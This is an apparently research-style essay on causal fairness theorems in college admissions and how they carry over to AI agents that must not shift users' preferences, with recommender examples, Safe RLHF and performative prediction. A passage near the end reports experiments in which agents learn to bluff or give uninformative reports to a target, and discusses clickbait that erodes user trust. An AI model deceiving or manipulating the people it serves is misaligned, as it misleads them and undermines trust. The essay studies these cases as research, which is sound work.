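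The proof uses the same reasoning in three steps. For any distribution of applicants and one possible outcome $y_0$, such as graduating, at most one efficient rule, $d^*$, has equal admission rates at $y_0$ and uses the full budget, so no other efficient rule could be fair.

Next, disturb the distribution slightly, but only among applicants with a different outcome $y_1$, by moving some members of one group across its cut-off. Nothing has changed at $y_0$, so $d^*$ is still the only candidate. But the share of $y_1$ applicants that $d^*$ admits from this group has changed. If the disturbance has size $\beta$, fairness now requires

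$$p^* = \frac{\eta + \beta\gamma}{\pi}$$

where $p^*$ is the other group's admission rate at $y_1$, $\pi$ is the mass of the disturbed group's $y_1$ applicants, $\eta$ is the part of that mass above the cut-off beforehand, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the disturbance adds to it. Since $\gamma$ is not zero, exactly one value of $\beta$ satisfies the equation. For example, if both groups have chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cut-off of 0.5 admits 25% of the would-be non-graduates in each. Any disturbance that raises this to 26% in one group breaks the equality.

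The last step extends this from one line of disturbances to the whole space of distributions. If there are only finitely many types of applicant, a distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and "almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, like a line drawn in a square. With continuous scores, the space has infinitely many dimensions, and no measure on it has all the usual properties of volume. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore use the theory of *prevalence*, under which a set is negligible if there is a suitable finite-dimensional family of disturbances such that, from any starting point, the disturbances that land in the set have zero volume. The disturbances from the second step provide such a family.

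"Almost every" in this sense isn't a frequency, because real colleges aren't drawn at random from a space of distributions. Two groups with identical prospects are a mathematically negligible exception, but a designer might have good reason to expect groups that are close to identical. The theorem also doesn't measure how much anyone loses. If the groups are nearly identical, a fair rule can be dominated by a margin too small to matter. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a much expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write that the spirit of the critique also applies to approximate constraints, which allow a small difference between groups. But a loose enough constraint will allow an efficient rule, and in the invented case a tolerance of six or seven percentage points would be enough.

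Nilforoshan and colleagues derive the same result for ordinary equalized odds, which uses the outcomes people actually had, so the argument does not depend on the outcomes being counterfactual. The problem arises because a decision rule must satisfy more equalities than it has cut-offs to adjust, so one can ask whether an agent that must leave a user's taste unchanged has the same problem.

A fairness rule with fewer equalities is easier to satisfy efficiently. *Counterfactual predictive parity* requires only that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated. Efficient rules can sometimes satisfy this, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can if the chances of graduating follow beta distributions with equal concentration and a lower average in $a_1$. With equal cut-offs, the rejected applicants from $a_1$ would then have worse prospects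 than those from $a_0$. To equalize their prospects, the college would have to set a higher cut-off for $a_1$, and such rules are off the Pareto frontier.

### Ties and moving utilities

The density condition is necessary for the theorem. Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a college with room for three quarters of its applicants, half of whom have a utility of exactly 1 while the rest are spread between 1 and 2. An efficient college admits everyone above 1 and fills the remaining places from the tied applicants. The stakeholder is indifferent between the tied applicants, so the college can admit them at rates that depend on their group and predicted outcome, in a way that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. If the distribution shifts a little, the college can adjust the rates, so the exceptions to the theorem fill a whole region of the space of distributions and aren't negligible. Real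 test scores come in whole numbers and do produce ties, but on a fine scale each tied block is small and leaves the college little freedom to vary the rates.

Theorem 1 doesn't strictly cover the admissions example for counterfactual equalized odds, even though the case with two cut-offs runs into the same obstacle. The theorem holds the utility functions fixed while the distribution varies, but the stakeholders' utility includes the chance of graduating, which changes with the joint distribution of scores and outcomes. This problem doesn't arise for path-specific fairness, because there the disturbances change only the scores that applicants would have had in the other group, not their actual scores or chances of graduating.

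### When fairness requires a lottery

The 50% lottery in the simulation is an instance of Theorem 2, which concerns fairness given everything the college observes ($W = X$). The argument is short when there are finitely many scores. Suppose a rule is counterfactually fair, and the applicants it treats best are high scorers in $a_0$, whom it admits with probability 0.9. Suppose that in $a_1$ such an applicant would have had a high score with probability 0.5, a middling one with probability 0.3 and a low one with probability 0.2. Fairness then requires

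$$0.9 = 0.5\,d(a_1, \text{high}) + 0.3\,d(a_1, \text{middle}) + 0.2\,d(a_1, \text{low})$$

Since 0.9 is the highest probability the rule gives anyone, the right-hand side can reach 0.9 only if all three of its probabilities are 0.9. So everyone in $a_1$ gets in with probability 0.9. A low scorer in $a_0$ would have had a 0.9 chance in $a_1$ whatever their score there, so fairness requires that they get 0.9 as well. Every applicant must therefore have the same chance, and the budget caps it at $b$.

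In general, the theorem lets the college use any characteristic that race doesn't affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could select by age but still not by score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues draw the same conclusion for path-specific fairness along $A \to E \to T \to D$. Their proof changes both the score and the group label that enters the decision, but their definition would keep the label fixed, because the direct arrow from race to the decision is not on that path. Read literally, the definition therefore also allows a separate lottery for each group. The college's rule is dominated in either case, because selecting by score within a group produces more graduates than a lottery within that group.

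The argument works only if people with the same score in one world have varied scores in the other, so it fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. In the simulation, moving an applicant from $a_0$ to $a_1$ lowers their score by $7 + E + M$ points, where $E$ and $M$ are their values in $a_0$, and the college observes neither. If the equation for $T$ had no $EM$ term, the drop would be 8 points for everyone. The group averages would be 58 and 50, and a college with cut-offs at those scores would admit the top half of each group. This rule would be counterfactually fair, because anyone above 58 in one world would be above 50 in the other. It would also be on the frontier, since a stakeholder with the right positive $\lambda$ would choose it.

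Theorem 1 also doesn't cover a constant shift, because if an applicant's score in one group determines their score in the other, the two utilities lie on a single curve and have no joint density. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are rare, since race presumably affects scores in complex ways. But *Counterfactual Fairness* uses an equation of this kind, $X = \alpha A + e$, to illustrate how the college could deduce the background term $e$ from race and score and base its predictions on $e$.

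Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, compares this equation with one in which a person's error term takes different but correlated values across worlds. No experiment can distinguish the two equations, yet which predictions count as fair depends on which one is used. If that is right, whether counterfactual fairness forces a lottery can depend on an assumption nobody can test.

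### Is the constraint really that strict?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to *demographic parity*, a much simpler condition that requires the college to admit the same share of each group. If the two were equivalent, admitting the top half of each group would always be counterfactually fair, and the college would rarely need a lottery.

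*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when nothing confounds the effect of the protected attribute, but Silva shows that the converse is false. If each person's score is standardised within their own group, using $(X - \mu_A)/\sigma_A$, the result has the same distribution in both groups. Whether it is fair to an individual, however, depends on the correlation between the scores that person would have as a member of each group. A student slightly above the median of their own group might have been below the median of the other had they belonged to it, so a rule that admits the top half of each group would admit them in one case and reject them in the other. This objection therefore does not refute Theorem 2.

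Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, also objects to treating predictions and decisions as the same thing. Counterfactual fairness was meant for predictions about individuals. A college can make a fair prediction of each applicant's success and then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when deciding whom to admit. Nilforoshan and colleagues say they apply the definitions only to decisions, and their theorems don't cover a college that separates prediction from decision in this way. But to reach the frontier, that college would still have to rank the members of each group by their actual chance of graduating. A prediction that leaves out the effects of race may rank them differently.

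Silva also questions what the college should predict. If applicants from a disadvantaged group graduate less often because life at college is harder for them, a rule that maximises the number of graduates treats this hardship as fixed. Silva suggests that institutions could carry more of the risk, for example by making it easy for struggling students to transfer to a more suitable programme. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would probably treat this as an argument for a different utility function. They recommend stating the desired outcomes directly and designing the policy around them, instead of using formal fairness conditions.

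### Who counts as a stakeholder

The stakeholders' agreement depends on a utility function that counts only this college's graduates and ignores $Y(0)$. In the earlier swap, suppose the applicant with a 0.8 chance of graduating here would have a 0.75 chance at another college, while the one with a 0.5 chance here would have only a 0.1 chance elsewhere. A stakeholder who cares about the total number of graduates would oppose the swap, because admitting the first applicant adds 0.05 expected graduates and admitting the second adds 0.4. Theorem 1 can apply if all stakeholders count total graduates, but not if some of them count only the college's own. The two kinds of stakeholder rank applicants within a group differently, so their utilities are not consistent and efficient rules need not be cut-offs.

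The better alternative must also be available. In the simulation, it uses a different cut-off for each race. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *SFFA v. Harvard* bars colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. A college bound by that ruling could not use race-specific cut-offs, and there may be no lawful rule that everyone would prefer to the causally fair one. To show that there is, the theorem would have to be proved again for lawful rules only.

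None of the stakeholders is an applicant. If each applicant cares only about getting a place, the lottery is not dominated. The college already fills all its places, so any change that raises one applicant's chance lowers someone else's.

This conflict arises from a shortage of places, which not every decision involves. Corbett-Davies and colleagues contrast admissions with screening for diabetes, where a clinic could in principle test everyone. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, each patient whose risk exceeds 2% is better off being tested. Suppose a fairness rule makes the clinic ignore some information about risk, so it fails to test a patient whose risk is 3%. That patient is worse off and no other patient benefits from the missed test, so the resulting policy is Pareto dominated even when the stakeholders are the patients themselves.

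## Does the fairness result hold for an agent that must leave something unchanged?

The fairness theorem doesn't transfer automatically, because a causal fairness rule restricts what influences a decision, whereas a no-change constraint restricts what the decision affects. The college must stop an applicant's race from affecting its decision, while the recommender must stop its decision from affecting the user's taste.

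The algebra is similar, though. When there are finitely many kinds of applicant, Nilforoshan and colleagues can write most of their fairness rules as linear equations in the admission probabilities. The no-change constraint is also a set of linear equations. Let $x$ be the context, meaning whatever the recommender knows about the user and the moment, and let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that it shows feed $a$. For every context $x$ and every value $z$ of the user's taste, the constraint requires

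$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, P(z \mid a, x) = P(z \mid \bar a, x)$$

where $P(z \mid a, x)$ is the chance that the user ends up with taste $z$ after feed $a$, and $\bar a$ is the default.

These equations show that the constraint often leaves the default as the agent's only option, and that the default can then be strongly Pareto dominated. Neither derivation comes from a published paper, and all the numbers in them are invented.

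### When only the default is left

Suppose the user's taste for politics can end up low, medium or high, with these probabilities:

| Feed | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (default) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Local news | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Politics | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose the recommender shows local news with probability $p$, politics with probability $q$, and the mixed feed otherwise. The chance of a high taste is then $0.1 + 0.2q$, which equals the default's 0.1 only if $q = 0$. When $q = 0$, the chance of a low taste is $0.6 - 0.3p$, which equals the default's 0.6 only if $p = 0$. The recommender therefore has to show the mixed feed every time.

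The general condition is that the distributions of $Z$ under the available actions are *affinely independent*, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1 (negative weights count too). Subtracting the default's distribution from both sides of the constraint gives

$$\sum_{a \neq \bar a} \pi(a \mid x)\,\big[P(z \mid a, x) - P(z \mid \bar a, x)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every } z$$

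Under affine independence, these differences cancel only if every weight is zero. Every action except the default therefore has probability zero.

If there are no more actions than values of $Z$, this happens for almost every set of distributions, in the same sense as in the fairness theorem. Three points placed at random in a triangle almost never fall on one line. With more actions than values, affine independence is impossible and the agent may have some freedom. Add a fourth feed, about gardening, with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The recommender can now show gardening half of the time and local news and politics a quarter of the time each, and the user's taste has exactly the default distribution:

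$$\tfrac12(0.8, 0.2, 0) + \tfrac14(0.3, 0.6, 0.1) + \tfrac14(0.5, 0.2, 0.3) = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$$

This lottery meets the constraint, but it may change many users' tastes, some in one direction and some in the other. A designer who wants each user to end up as they would have under the default needs a stricter rule, and no experiment could check whether the agent follows it.

The collapse resembles the lottery that counterfactual fairness forces on the simulated college. In both cases the constraint applies separately to every observable type of case and removes almost all of the decision-maker's discretion. But the college's lottery is wasteful whatever the designer does, because it ignores test scores. The recommender's designer chooses the default feed and can vary it between contexts, so if the default is excellent, an agent that can only follow it loses very little.

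*Double fairness* causes a similar collapse. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) requires a policy to treat two groups alike and to give them equal expected outcomes. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome from 0.5 to 0.6 in one group and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the other. Treating a third of each group brings both averages to about 0.53, and no other shared treatment rate makes them equal. For some other outcomes, no shared rate makes the averages equal, so no policy is doubly fair. A no-change constraint always allows at least one policy, because the default satisfies it. Similarly, inaction always passes the cautious test for changing preferences that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

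### The same shift at two prices

Whether the default is dominated depends on the stakeholders. Suppose each values a policy at $r - \lambda m$, where $r$ is the average benefit to users, $m$ is the average chance that a user's preference shifts from its starting point, and $\lambda$ is how much the stakeholder minds a shift. Like the diversity bonus in the admissions example, $\lambda$ can be any non-negative number.

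The recommender operates in two contexts equally often. In one, a user is looking for advice about a health problem, and the default feed offers nothing useful. In the other, an election is under way, and the default feed includes campaign posts that change the preferences of 30% of users. A more careful feed leaves out most of those posts.

| Context | Feed | Benefit $r$ | Chance of a shift $m$ |
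|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Health advice | Default | 0 | 0 |
| | Help | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2. Election | Default | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | Careful | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In each context the two feeds have different chances of a shift, so the no-change constraint forces the agent to use the default in both contexts. The averages are then $r = 0.25$ and $m = 0.15$. An agent free to show the helpful feed in context 1 and the careful feed in context 2 would get $r = 5.2$ and $m = 0.1$. This is better by $4.95 + 0.05\lambda$, which is positive for every stakeholder. Under the constraint, which was meant to protect users' preferences, users get less benefit and their preferences shift more often.

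This happens because the constraint trades benefit against the same kind of shift at very different rates. In context 1, the default gives up 10 units of benefit to avoid a 0.1 chance of a shift, so it is the better choice only for someone with $\lambda \ge 100$. In context 2, the default accepts an extra 0.2 chance of a shift for another 0.1 units of benefit, so it is better only for someone with $\lambda \le 0.5$, and no stakeholder would choose both defaults. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves a general version of this test for an agent that serves two parties. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it is optimal for some fixed pair of weights on their interests.

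The result depends on the default feed shifting some users. If the default never shifted anyone, any policy that every stakeholder preferred would also need an average shift of zero, because stakeholders with a large enough $\lambda$ would otherwise object. Such a policy would satisfy the constraint, so the agent could already have chosen it. The constrained agent's best policy is therefore never strongly dominated when the default shifts no one and $\lambda$ has no upper limit. But if every stakeholder's $\lambda$ is below 100, everyone prefers help to the default in context 1, which shows that the default policy is dominated without using context 2.

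Stakeholders' choice to measure a shift from the user's starting point also matters. Someone might instead think that a user who would have changed their mind during the campaign has a right to do so, and that the careful feed interferes by keeping campaign posts from them. If $m$ measured departures from the default, the default policy would score zero in both contexts, and people with a large $\lambda$ would prefer it to any policy that departs from it. A designer who chose the mixed feed as the default because it represents ordinary life might well take this view. The view is harder to defend if the default is just the feed the company happened to be using.

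### Limiting the total instead

A designer could limit the average shift over all contexts instead of fixing the shift in each one. With a cap of 0.15, the same average as under the two defaults, the best policy is to always show help in context 1 and to choose between the two feeds with equal probability in context 2.

| Rule | Benefit $r$ | Chance of a shift $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| No change in either context | 0.25 | 0.15 |
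| Average shift of at most 0.10 | 5.2 | 0.10 |
| Average shift of at most 0.15 | 5.225 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 5.25 | 0.20 |

For these stakeholders, the best policy under such a cap is never strongly dominated. Suppose another policy were better for everyone. It would have to bring more benefit, or the person with $\lambda = 0$ wouldn't prefer it. Its average shift couldn't be higher, or people with a very large $\lambda$ would reject it. But then it would also meet the cap, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

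In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. They show that maximising reward under caps on average costs is equivalent to maximising reward minus each cost times a fixed multiplier, and that varying the caps traces the same Pareto front as varying the multipliers. In the recommender example with the 0.15 cap, the multiplier is 0.5 in both contexts. The proof works because, for any two policies, some third policy visits each combination of state and action with exactly the average of their discounted frequencies.

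Their theorem assumes *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to meet every limit with room to spare. A no-change constraint requires equality, so no policy can meet it with room to spare. The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy. For a neural network, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is small if the network can approximate every policy closely.

Language models are already commonly trained with caps on averages. *Safe RLHF*, for example, learns one score for a response's helpfulness and another for its harmfulness, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a threshold. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that such a threshold is too easy to meet. If a model answers one prompt with a harm score of −10 and another with a score of 5,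 where anything above zero is unsafe, the average is −2.5 and the model passes. They call this "safety compensation" and propose penalising every unsafe response, without letting very safe responses offset the penalty.

By the learned harm score, 44% of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, were safe before training, compared with 91% after Safe RLHF and 96% after training with the stricter penalty. The stricter penalty also raised average helpfulness by 1.01 points, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. An exact solution to the capped problem could hardly do worse on both average helpfulness and average harm, so much of the difference probably comes from how well each algorithm trains. The trade-off was clearer on Llama 3.2-3B, where SACPO, another method that caps average harm, raised helpfulness by 2.90 points but left only 54% of responses safe. The stricter penalty raised helpfulness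 by just 0.16 points, but 91% of responses were safe.

Peng and colleagues have a good reason to reject averaging for harmful responses, because an especially harmless answer to one person doesn't help someone else who received dangerous advice. Their rule is also less rigid than a no-change constraint, since a response may score anywhere below the harm limit. Two successors to Safe RLHF compromise between averaging and limiting each response. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one requires the safety limit to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

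For influence on preferences, Kanwal and Tran (2026) combine a total and a separate limit in *Constructive Alignment*. Their rule compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy, which for an educational system might be a human tutor. It sets a budget $B$ for the divergence summed over time and a maximum $\delta_{\max}$ for the divergence at any one moment:

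$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

The budget lets the system use its influence where it does the most good. The limit at each moment is meant to prevent large or rapid shifts, but when it binds, the rate at which the system trades influence for benefit again differs between moments. The system may then give up a large benefit at one moment while using influence for small benefits at others. Because $\Delta_\theta$ is a distance, a system also uses up budget when it shifts people less than the baseline does, so the careful feed in the election example would count as influence under this rule.

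### The person who bears the shift

The stakeholders so far all care about averages. Suppose instead that contexts 1 and 2 involve different people, and a user in context 1 cares only about whether their own preferences shift. Their chance of a shift is zero under the default and 0.1 under the helpful feed. The helpful feed makes this user worse off, even though it makes the preferences of somebody in context 2 less likely to shift.

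Adding this user to the list of stakeholders puts the default policy back on the Pareto frontier. Any alternative that the user accepts must keep the default in context 1, so it can differ only in context 2. The careful feed reduces the benefit there from 0.5 to 0.4, so the stakeholder with $\lambda = 0$ objects. The average cap can't prevent this user's complaint, because it lets the agent increase the risk to one person if it reduces the risk elsewhere.

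A user in context 1 who also values the health advice would usually accept the risk, unless their own $\lambda$ is above 100. The complaint also disappears if the two contexts are different weeks in one person's life, because that person faces an average risk of 0.1 instead of 0.15 and gets far more benefit. So a total cap is easiest to defend when it covers one person's experience over time. A cap over a whole population has to be justified to the people whose risk goes up.

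### How much of the fairness proof carries over

The proof about colleges first shows that every efficient admissions rule sets a cut-off for each group. Similarly, each of the recommender's efficient policies has a single weight $\lambda$, and in every context the agent shows the feed with the highest $r - \lambda m$, with some freedom when there is a tie. The next step, which shows that at most one efficient rule can satisfy the constraint, also carries over. When the distributions of $Z$ are affinely independent, only one policy of any kind satisfies the constraint.

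The next step fails. Nilforoshan and colleagues disturb the distribution of applicants slightly, so that the only remaining candidate stops being fair. But the default policy satisfies the no-change constraint under every distribution, because the constraint compares it with itself. A disturbance would have to push the default off the frontier instead, and a small one may not be enough when the agent has a finite number of feeds. If the election default shifted only 5% of users instead of 30%, it would be better than the careful feed for everyone, and people with $\lambda$ above 100 would want the default in both contexts. Small changes in the numbers would not alter this. The exceptions therefore fill a whole region of the space of problems, and it is false that a no-change constraint almost always leads to strongly dominated behaviour in this setting.

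*Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025) contains the closest published theorem. It considers a firm that sells in several connected markets, and shows that a rule setting lower and upper limits on the firm's prices is generically Pareto inefficient, meaning inefficient in all but a negligible set of cases. The efficient prices form a curve in a space with one dimension for each market, and prices set under such a rule almost never lie on that curve. A finite set of feeds differs because one choice can be efficient over a whole range of values of $\lambda$, so an efficient default need not be a rare exception.

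The argument about curves does work for an agent that can adjust its influence smoothly, for example by varying the share of political posts in the feed. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, and let $R_x(m)$ be the greatest benefit available in context $x$ when the chance of a shift is $m$. Assume that the benefit grows with diminishing returns, so that randomising between different amounts of influence never helps. The no-change constraint then fixes $m$ at the default level $\bar m_x$ in each context. If the agent could move a little in either direction from both defaults, the result is on the frontier only if

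$$R_1'(\bar m_1) = R_2'(\bar m_2)$$

where $R_x'$ is the extra benefit per unit of extra shift. If the two slopes are 3 and 2, raising the chance of a shift by 0.01 in context 1 and lowering it by 0.01 in context 2 gains about 0.03 units of benefit in one and loses about 0.02 in the other. The average shift stays the same, so every stakeholder prefers the change.

The method of disturbances now works. Adding $\beta m$ to the benefit in context 1 raises the slope there by $\beta$. Exactly one value of $\beta$ makes the slopes equal, just as exactly one size of disturbance kept the college's rule fair. Equal slopes are therefore a negligible exception in the sense that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, and for these smooth problems a no-change constraint almost always leads to strongly dominated behaviour. The assumption that the agent can move in both directions matters because it excludes a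 default that shifts nobody.

There seems to be no published proof that the fairness result holds for an agent that must leave something unchanged, even for a single decision. A proof for agents that act over many steps would be harder, since today's feed can affect which contexts arise tomorrow. Two papers address related questions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) studies an agent that maximises reward among the policies that satisfy a norm written in formal logic, such as a home-care robot's duty to respect private spaces. It proves that the algorithm reaches a local optimum within that set, but not whether everyone would prefer a policy outside it. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) shows that a standard theorem on the efficiency of markets can fail when prices leave out effects on people's autonomy or on how their preferences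 form. Its remedies are taxes, liability and regulation that make those effects count. A single price on shifts in preference would be a remedy of this kind, whereas a no-change constraint can set a different price in every context.

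## When does an objective that ignores a causal path pick a dominated action?

A path-specific objective leaves every policy available, including those on the Pareto frontier, so the proof about colleges does not apply to it. The agent picks a dominated action only if some alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, yet scores no higher on the objective.

Whether that happens depends largely on the reward that the score leaves out. For an action $a$, call this amount

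$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_a] - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}]$$

The first term is the reward the agent will actually get. The second is the action's score, which is calculated with the delicate state held at its default. For the politics feed that earned 21 clicks and scored 9, $g$ is 12. When $g$ is large and positive for an action the agent rejects, the agent may be passing up a gain. When $g$ is negative for the action it chooses, the agent gets less reward than the score. Either mistake can lead to a dominated choice, provided the better alternative is at least as good for everyone else.

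### Gains the agent passes up

In Farquhar and colleagues' ice-cream example, the path-specific agent goes the long way for a reward of 1 instead of pushing a person into the river and collecting 10 by the short route. The example doesn't specify the person's preferences, so suppose the person values standing on the path at 0 and being in the river at $w$. Suppose also that the ice cream keeps melting, so the long way earns only 0.5 after a delay. This breaks the tie between going the long way at once and pushing the person first.

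| Plan | Score | Actual reward | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Barge, then long way | 0.5 | 0.5 | $w$ |
| Barge, then short way | 0 | 10 | $w$ |

The agent takes the long way whatever $w$ is, because $w$ doesn't enter its score. On a hot day the person might enjoy a swim, say with $w = 2$. Barging and taking the short way would then give the agent's owner 9 more and the person 2 more, so the long way is strongly Pareto dominated. If $w = 0$, only the owner would gain, so the long way is dominated, but not strongly. If $w$ is negative, any plan that includes barging makes the person worse off, and the long way is on the frontier. This holds even at $w = -0.01$, where the owner gives up 9 to spare the person a loss of 0.01, because Pareto dominance does not weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

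People are often happy to step aside. Suppose the agent can ask the person to move, and moving leaves them no worse off. Their position is still delicate state, so asking and then taking the short way scores 0, the same as barging through. The agent doesn't ask, and its choice is dominated again. A rule that took the person's consent into account could treat the two plans differently.

In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained path-specific agents on two small games that happen to illustrate both outcomes. In each game, a signaller makes a move, and a target sees it and responds. The path-specific version cuts the causal arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision.

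One example is a war game in which the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and it attacks only if the signaller retreats. An ordinary agent always defends, bluffing when weak. The path-specific agent ignores the effect of its move on the target, so it retreats when weak. From the stated payoffs, bluffing earns the signaller 2.9 on average and the target 0.9, while honesty earns them 2.8 and 1.0. The honest policy is on the Pareto frontier because 1 is the most the target can get, and every other signaller policy gives the target less.

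In the other game, the target bets on which of three equally likely numbers came up, and only the signaller can see the answer. The signaller earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. With the arrow cut, every report has the same score, so the signaller has no reason to tell the truth and learns nothing. Suppose it reports at random, and gets 1 for a right bet and 2 for the profitable wrong one. It then averages 0.4, and the target wins a third of its bets. If it always told the truth, it would average 1 and the target would win every time.

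An honest policy therefore strongly dominates the random reports. Sahbane and colleagues found that agents trained with a different method, which replaces deceptive policies with a safe one during training, learned to report honestly in this game. They note that a path-specific agent will not persuade, teach or coordinate with people either, since all of these work by influencing someone.

### Rewards that never arrive

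Suppose an agent has two actions. Action $a$ yields 5 if the user's preference stays the same and 0 if it changes, but $a$ always changes it. Action $b$ yields 4 and changes nothing.

| Action | Score | Actual reward | Does the preference change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| $b$ | 4 | 4 | No |

The agent picks $a$, expecting 5, and gets 0. Everyone who values reward and doesn't want the preference to change is better off with $b$, so for these stakeholders $a$ is strongly dominated. An ordinary reward maximiser would choose $b$. When the designer cuts the path through the user's preference, the agent loses its incentive to avoid changing the user as well as its incentive to change them.

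Clickbait can work like this. It does well with users who trust the feed, but it uses up their trust. Carroll and colleagues model this in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions. One objective in the model judges every recommendation by the preferences the user would have had without the system. This objective, which they liken to Farquhar and colleagues' method, selects clickbait. An objective that forbids any change in the user's preferences selects news.

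Whether clickbait is dominated in this model depends on who the stakeholders are. Disillusioned users prefer news, and a platform that adds up users' ratings as they come in also prefers it over a long enough run. But clickbait is the best thing to show at every step by the standards of the user who has not yet lost trust, so it is on the Pareto frontier if that user's judgement counts.

A starker case comes from research on *performative prediction*, in which models change the data they are meant to predict. An election forecast, for instance, can affect turnout. Modellers often handle this by retraining on the latest data, each time treating the data as fixed. Each retraining amounts to using a path-specific objective with a fixed state. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest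 loss of any model when each is evaluated on the data it produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that an optimal model need not be stable. Retraining can therefore move a modeller away from the best available model.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which retraining leads to the worst one. In a one-dimensional version, the model is a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the data settle at $z = \varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is

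$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\beta\theta z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$$

Suppose $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$. A modeller who treats $z$ as fixed minimises the loss by setting $\theta = z$. Starting from $\theta = 1$, the data settle at 0.75, so the next model is 0.75. The data then move to about 0.56, the model follows, and both continue towards 0. Substituting $z = 0.75\theta$ into the loss gives the true loss, $-0.25\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = \pm 1$ and highest at 0. The modeller therefore starts with an optimal model and makes it worse at every step.

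The modeller is the only stakeholder here, so every other model dominates the one that retraining approaches. The same holds for any $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 1. Miller and colleagues also show that the loss from reaching the stable model can be arbitrarily large if $\theta$ can range widely enough.

### Why neither outcome is a rare exception

Path-specific objectives have no "almost always" result like that of Nilforoshan and colleagues, because dominated and undominated choices each fill a whole region of the space of problems.

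To see this, let $a$ change the user's preference with probability $c$ instead of always. Its score is still 5, so the agent still picks it, but its actual reward is $5(1-c)$ on average. Suppose, as in the recommender examples, that each stakeholder values an action at its reward minus $\lambda$ times the chance of a shift, for some $\lambda \ge 0$. Then $b$ is better than $a$ by

$$4 - 5(1-c) + \lambda c = 5c - 1 + \lambda c$$

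If $c$ is above 0.2, this is positive for every stakeholder and $a$ is strongly dominated. If $c$ is below 0.2, a stakeholder with $\lambda = 0$ prefers $a$, so $a$ is on the frontier.

Away from the boundary, small changes to the payoffs don't affect whether the agent's choice is dominated. At $c = 0.9$, if each payoff moves by at most 0.4 in either direction, the agent still picks $a$, which scores at least 4.6 against at most 4.4 for $b$. But $a$ delivers at most 0.9 and $b$ at least 3.6, so the choice remains dominated. At $c = 0.1$, the choice remains undominated if no payoff moves by more than 0.2.

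The ice-cream example is just as robust. The long way is dominated when $w = 2$ but not when $w = -2$, and shifting $w$ and the rewards for reaching the ice cream by up to 0.2 doesn't change either result.

So path-specific objectives neither almost always nor almost never lead to dominated choices. To estimate how often they do in practice, one would need to know how often people welcome an agent's influence and how often that influence reduces reward. If the delicate state is stable, as Farquhar and colleagues require, harmful side effects like those of $a$ should be uncommon. Stability doesn't help the person who would gladly have stepped aside, because the problem there is a good effect that the agent never tries to bring about.

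### A test using weights

There is a general way to check whether a particular choice is dominated. Give each stakeholder $i$ a weight $k_i > 0$ and add up their actual utilities:

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i k_i\, u_i(\pi)$$

If a policy maximises $W$ for some set of positive weights, it is on the frontier. A policy that dominated it would raise at least one term of the sum and lower none, so it would have a higher total. Any positive weights will do, even if they are unfair or nobody endorses them.

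The converse, that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of utilities, requires an agent that can mix policies by choosing between them at random at the start. The achievable combinations of utilities then form a convex set, and at each efficient point a flat surface touches this set without cutting into it. The tilt of that surface gives the weights. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a well-known result in economics, but points out that it guarantees only that the weights are non-negative and not all zero.

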